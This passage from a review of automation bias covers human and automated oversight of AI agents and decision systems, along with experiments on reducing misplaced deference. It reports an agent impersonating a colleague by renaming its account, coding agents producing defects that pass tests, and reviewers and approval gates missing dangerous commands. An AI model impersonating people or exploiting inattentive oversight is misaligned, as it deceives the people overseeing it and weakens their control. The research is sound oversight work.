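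If staff changed 0.58% of the profiles, their changes can't have raised or lowered accuracy by more than 0.58 percentage points. A high override rate doesn't show that review is useful either, since most of the judges described earlier who overruled a risk score made decisions worse by doing so. To find out whether a low override rate reflects an accurate system or inattentive reviewers, an agency has to re-examine a random sample of the outputs that staff accepted, or plant some errors and count how many staff catch.

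### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many ask a person for permission before they act. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful users might approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they don't approve everything by reflex, though some rejections may be a matter of taste.

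Anthropic tested this in a coding study for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, it replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through an automated classifier that blocks risky actions. The counts below are calculated from the totals it published.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
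| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89.0%. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

The testers may have taken less care than they would at work because mistakes in the test environment could not damage their own code. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check. It did not report how many safe commands the check wrongly blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the unsafe ones.

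The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision.

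### How much there is to read

If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a proper look at each takes 30 seconds, the reviewer will spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on approvals. An international research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), accepts that people can't approve every action as agents' tasks grow longer. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and review other actions in batches.

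The placement of those points matters because an agent's mistake may come long before its visible result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed the records of 95 failed runs. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so an attentive reader might have noticed the error in time. However, a language model annotated the records, and the researchers did not test whether people would notice this evidence.

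In one run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. A supervisor could have stopped the failure by reviewing just those two, but the last part of the record alone would have shown only an agent waiting for an answer.

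### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the test did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not prove the code correct.

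Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Most had made some attempt to check.

| What happened in the 43 misses | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic test alone | 6 |
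| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The study therefore suggests that automation bias can occur even when people try to check the work. Someone who asks the agent to "check the code" is again relying on the machine's judgement instead of her own.

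Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After seeing their results from the first half of the study, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make additional checks than before, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure may also have made them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure.

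The catch rate may not carry over to real work. It ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so different defects would have produced a different average. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, which should have made people more suspicious than a more reliable agent would have. But one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. No group wrote the code without the agent, so the study can't show whether people would have made fewer errors working alone.

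### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that supervising AI agents leads to approval fatigue and the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about.

They add a possible feedback loop. Developers may use approvals to train or evaluate later versions of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, simple summaries over accurate ones, making the next supervisor's job harder.

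Mitchell and colleagues rely on older automation research, studies of people writing or reasoning with chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own work, rather than an experiment of their own. One of their main sources is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers in that study trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is good evidence of risky habits, but it doesn't show that months of supervising agents caused them.

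Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up. The newer experiments partly support both sides. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, which looks like fatigue, while participants in the coding study improved after seeing their mistakes. Supervisors may therefore be able to learn, but only if someone tells them what they missed, which seldom happens in ordinary work. Neither experiment ran long enough to measure a lasting loss of skill.

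### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

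These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

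The article requires reviewers to have awareness and ability but sets no minimum rate for catching errors. Participants in the coding study could reject the agent's code, and the researchers had warned them about the test's limits, yet they missed most of the silent defects. A provider could satisfy much of the article with training and a stop button, without measuring whether reviewers find errors.

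The Act also would not have covered most of the failures above. It exempts military systems, and Horizon was ordinary accounting software. Decisions about public benefits count as high-risk, but MiDAS would fall under the Act only if it met the legal definition of AI, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It has applied since 2018, whether or not the system uses AI. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

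Much depends on the word "solely". European data-protection authorities have advised that token review doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Poland's 0.58% would be a reason to examine whether staff made the decisions themselves, but it couldn't establish whether they did, for the reasons given above.

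### Whether required oversight does harm

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that they can make matters worse. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, but that the requirement still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed systems without having to show that they work. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who approved the output. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

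His first premise is well supported for reviewers who must approve a stream of outputs, as in Anthropic's test. His claim about reassurance is harder to test. Michigan adopted a very bad system without examining it properly, even though the state had not promised that anyone would review its findings. Poland fits his account better, because staff could formally overrule the system but hardly ever did.

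Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that, besides catching errors, a human may be involved to give reasons, take responsibility, or protect the dignity of the person affected. Someone accused of fraud may reasonably want an official to hear her explanation, even if a computer would be right more often.

Appeals can also be much better at finding errors than routine approval. The person appealing knows facts the machine lacks and has a strong motive to find the mistake. In Michigan, appeals overturned the great majority of the fraud findings that reached them. The failure was in giving people the notice they needed to appeal. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against an official who approves outputs in bulk than against one who hears from the people affected.

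Using a reviewer to secure accountability can put the blame on someone who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

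Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator, and the one in Tempe had been looking at her phone. But it suggests that a reviewer should answer for an error only if she had the time, information and authority to prevent it. The sub-postmasters did not review Horizon's output, but they were in a similar position because the Post Office held them liable for Horizon's figures without giving them the records needed to check those figures.

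## Tests of ways to reduce misplaced deference

A remedy that leads a human reviewer to accept fewer of a machine's mistakes improves decisions only if it does not also lead her to reject too many of its correct answers. Making her trust the machine less in general raises both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, and a good machine is right far more often than it is wrong. With a 75% accurate machine, each percentage point added to the wrongful override rate cancels three points added to the catch rate. With a 95% accurate machine, it cancels 19.

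### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is meant for people who form a general opinion of the machine and then follow its suggestions out of habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an experiment with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one version people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, in another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

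The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last column follows from the other two and is approximate.

| | AI wrong | All questions | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% | 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% | 67% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but also seems to have raised the wrongful override rate from about 28% to about 33%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The same changes with a 95% accurate AI would have lowered overall accuracy by almost four percentage points.

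*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants, including some on whether people should answer before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw the advice first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found the same in medical diagnosis, but seeing the advice first also made doctors more accurate overall. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their own answer when the AI contradicted it.

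*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The researchers counted missing an error as over-reliance and rejecting a sound plan as under-reliance.

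Participants who examined assumptions missed fewer errors than those who considered changes, and according to the paper's abstract, this exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". But no group differed significantly from the control group on either measure. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who examined assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. The control group may have done well because everyone had to rate how ready the plan and draft were before the exercises began, which gave them a reason to look closely.

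Forcing has also failed in medical settings, including the heart-sound trial described earlier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

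Users' opinions are a poor guide to which procedure works. In Buçinca's experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Participants in the writing study rated doing both exercises as most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce their errors.

### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues, whose law-school experiment was described earlier, found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. An explanation should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones if it lets them see whether the machine's reasoning is sound, but people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

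*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI that was 75% accurate. Explanations lowered the wrongful override rate from 30.1% to 25.4% and the catch rate from 40.0% to 37.7%, though the second difference could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points. But participants were right only 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what they saw, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. The explanations helped mainly by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers.

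The same experiment tested another kind of openness by showing some participants separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, as well as the AI's overall answer. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of right answers from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, seeing them had almost no effect on either rate. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

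In five studies with 731 people, summarised by *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that she may keep a dog. If it adds that most leases allow pets, she still has to read her whole lease to check, but if it points her to clause 14, she can check in a few seconds. That should make it easier to confirm right answers as well as to reject wrong ones.

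The explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI had reached its answer but gave no new evidence about the car, so they did not make the answer easier to check. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasons made people more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong. Highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect.

The radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues compared three formats. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Ranges cover both cases where the accompanying explanation was sound and cases where it was faulty.

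| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone, or with a very brief explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses (first choice) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, which is true only in comparison with the list. Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 69% to 75% when they saw little more than the diagnosis. These figures are upper limits on the catch rate, because a radiologist can reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one.

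Radiologists were somewhat more likely to follow GPT-4's correct diagnoses when it showed step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned this way, which could account for part of the gain. Reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

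The list may have done badly because five named possibilities look complete, which discourages a doctor from thinking of a sixth. Visual explanations have not reliably protected doctors either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

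### Confidence displays

A machine can display the probability that each answer is right, so that people know which answers to check more carefully. This works only if the displayed confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers marked "70%" are right.

Suppose a machine is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It marks 800 answers "95%" and 200 answers "70%". A reviewer who is right 80% of the time accepts the first group and uses her own judgement on the second. Suppose also that within each group her errors are independent of the machine's.

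| | Labels calibrated | Labels meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors among the 200 | 60 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 48 | 16 |
| Right answers she spoils | 28 | 36 |
| Final right answers, of 1,000 | 920 | 880 |

Her policy gets 20 more cases right than the machine when the labels are calibrated and 20 fewer when they are meaningless, even though she behaves the same way in both cases. Real confidence scores, such as Claude Sonnet's in the study described earlier, fall between these extremes.

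According to *First Impressions* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that showing people a model's confidence can bring their trust closer to its actual reliability, but better-placed trust does not guarantee better decisions. One of Buçinca's comparison groups saw the AI's explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, its confidence. This group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people are less likely to accept wrong answers that begin with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depends on the exact phrase.

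### Telling people how often the machine errs

An overall error rate, unlike a confidence display, does not distinguish one case from another. Its main use is to correct false beliefs about the machine. *First Impressions* cites experiments by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people observed.

Correcting a false belief about an aid's reliability can increase deference. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated how reliable their aid was. Learning the true figure would have given them a reason to trust it more, and they might then have caught fewer of its errors and wrongly overridden it less often.

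A warning can also encourage checking without changing people's estimate of the error rate. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which people selected job applicants with an AI's recommendations. Participants who were told that the AI could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, which improved their decisions. But people need other information to check a recommendation against, and checking may not help if they don't know when to do it. In Skitka's training experiment, the strongest warning reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In a 2025 study by Tatasciore and Loft, feedback about whether people were trusting a system too much or too little did not help.

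### Accountability and money

In Kupfer's experiment, emphasising participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. Telling pilots they would be accountable had not helped in the 1990s either. A general sense of responsibility may have little effect on people who already believe they are being careful.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a more specific reason to make an effort. In one of the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% among people who could consult the AI. People without the AI got 28% right without payment. In another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised the share from 7% to 14%.

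Ignoring the AI was nearly always the right decision in these experiments, so they measure whether people reject wrong advice but reveal little about whether they accept correct advice. A payment that made people generally suspicious would have produced the same improvement. The chatbot experiment by Shaw and Nave, described earlier, is more informative because the chatbot was sometimes right. Payment combined with feedback led people to follow the chatbot more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Buçinca's forcing procedures did not achieve both improvements.

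Paying for accuracy and giving immediate feedback would be hard at work, because an employer can do so only if somebody soon finds out which decisions were right. When that isn't possible, the employer could score a random sample of decisions, though an expert would have to examine those cases again.

### Practice with planted errors

A reviewer checking an accurate machine encounters few errors, so an employer could plant some and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. A machine that is 99% accurate makes about 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, so planting 20 more would triple the number she encounters.

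Nourani and colleagues (2022) tested a similar approach by varying whether people saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. Explanations made participants more confident but did not correct these first impressions. Early practice on planted errors could also lead reviewers to underestimate a system and overrule more of its right answers.

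Feedback on specific mistakes may help people tell correct output from incorrect output. In the coding study described above, participants fixed more of the agent's silent defects after seeing their earlier results. However, everyone received this feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the reviewer will learn to find them while still missing the machine's mistakes, and her employer will overestimate how many real errors she catches. Someone must also keep the planted errors she misses from reaching a patient or customer.

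Teaching people more about the task itself avoids these problems. In a 2022 study by Dikmen and Burns, giving non-experts relevant knowledge helped them assess an AI's output critically and rely less on its wrong predictions. Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that health professionals trained in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI's wrong assessments of wounds. The researchers did not assign the training at random, so the trained professionals may have differed in other ways, such as experience.

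### Withholding advice

If a machine gives no advice on cases where it is likely to be wrong, people have nothing to defer to on those cases. They still decide every case, unlike in systems that let the machine decide some cases alone.

In Buçinca's study, when the AI was wrong, people working without it were right 49% of the time, while those who saw its suggestion and explanation were right 8% of the time. Withholding every wrong suggestion and showing every right one would have raised overall accuracy from 56% to about 66%, a much larger gain than cognitive forcing produced. But a designer who could identify every wrong suggestion could correct them instead.

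A realistic system will also withhold some right suggestions. In this task, each wrong suggestion withheld would raise the chance of a right answer by about 41 percentage points, and each right suggestion withheld would lower it by about 32. Withholding would therefore help only if at least 44% of the withheld suggestions were wrong. Only 25% of all suggestions were wrong, so the machine's confidence would have to predict its errors fairly well.

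*From model failure to system harm* cites a strategy of this kind that reduced automation bias. However, people may take a missing output to mean that nothing is wrong, as clinicians apparently did in the study of respiratory failure described earlier. A message such as "no assessment made" might prevent this mistake better than a blank space, but researchers would have to test this.

### What the reviewed studies measured

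Across their 35 studies, Romeo and Conti find that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Complex explanations can overload people, and simple ones can give them unjustified confidence. They think getting people to check the machine's output themselves is more promising, and recommend designing explanations that encourage this. The recommendation fits the results of Kupfer's and Vasconcelos's groups.

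The evidence behind the review is less suitable for judging remedies. The most common measure was agreement with the AI's wrong recommendations, which leaves out responses to its right ones and can be calculated without testing anyone unaided. Some studies did include an unaided test. Buçinca's group tested people without the AI, and Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 doctors interpret heart traces with and without a computer's diagnosis. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had no such test, so the drop in accuracy that the review reports was not measured against the radiologists' unaided performance.

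Three of the reviewed studies found no general automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants used an algorithm's scores to help decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more likely to act on low scores when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch. Because they followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype, a remedy that only encouraged them to trust their own judgement could have made their decisions worse.

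### A worked comparison

The table shows how two remedies would perform over 10,000 cases, given a hypothetical machine that is 95% accurate and a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. The first remedy makes the reviewer more suspicious in general, which doubles both rates. The second gives her a quick way to check the machine's answers, which doubles only the catch rate.

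| | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 500 | 95.00% |
| Reviewer without a remedy | 150 | 95 | 445 | 95.55% |
| Both rates doubled | 300 | 190 | 390 | 96.10% |
| Only the catch rate doubled | 300 | 95 | 295 | 97.05% |

General suspicion helps here because the reviewer was already correcting more answers than she spoiled. Doubling both rates doubles her net contribution, from 55 cases to 110. The second remedy raises it to 205.

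The benefit of suspicion is easily lost. If it had raised the wrongful override rate to 3% instead of 2%, the reviewer would have spoiled 285 right answers, and 485 errors would have remained, more than before the remedy. The remedy can also do harm when the machine is more accurate. With a 98% accurate machine and no remedy, the reviewer would correct 60 errors and spoil 98 right answers, a net loss of 38. Doubling both rates would double that loss to 76, while doubling only the catch rate would turn it into a gain of 22. The remedy raises the catch rate from 30% to 60% in each case, so an employer who measured only that rate could not tell whether the remedy had reduced total errors.
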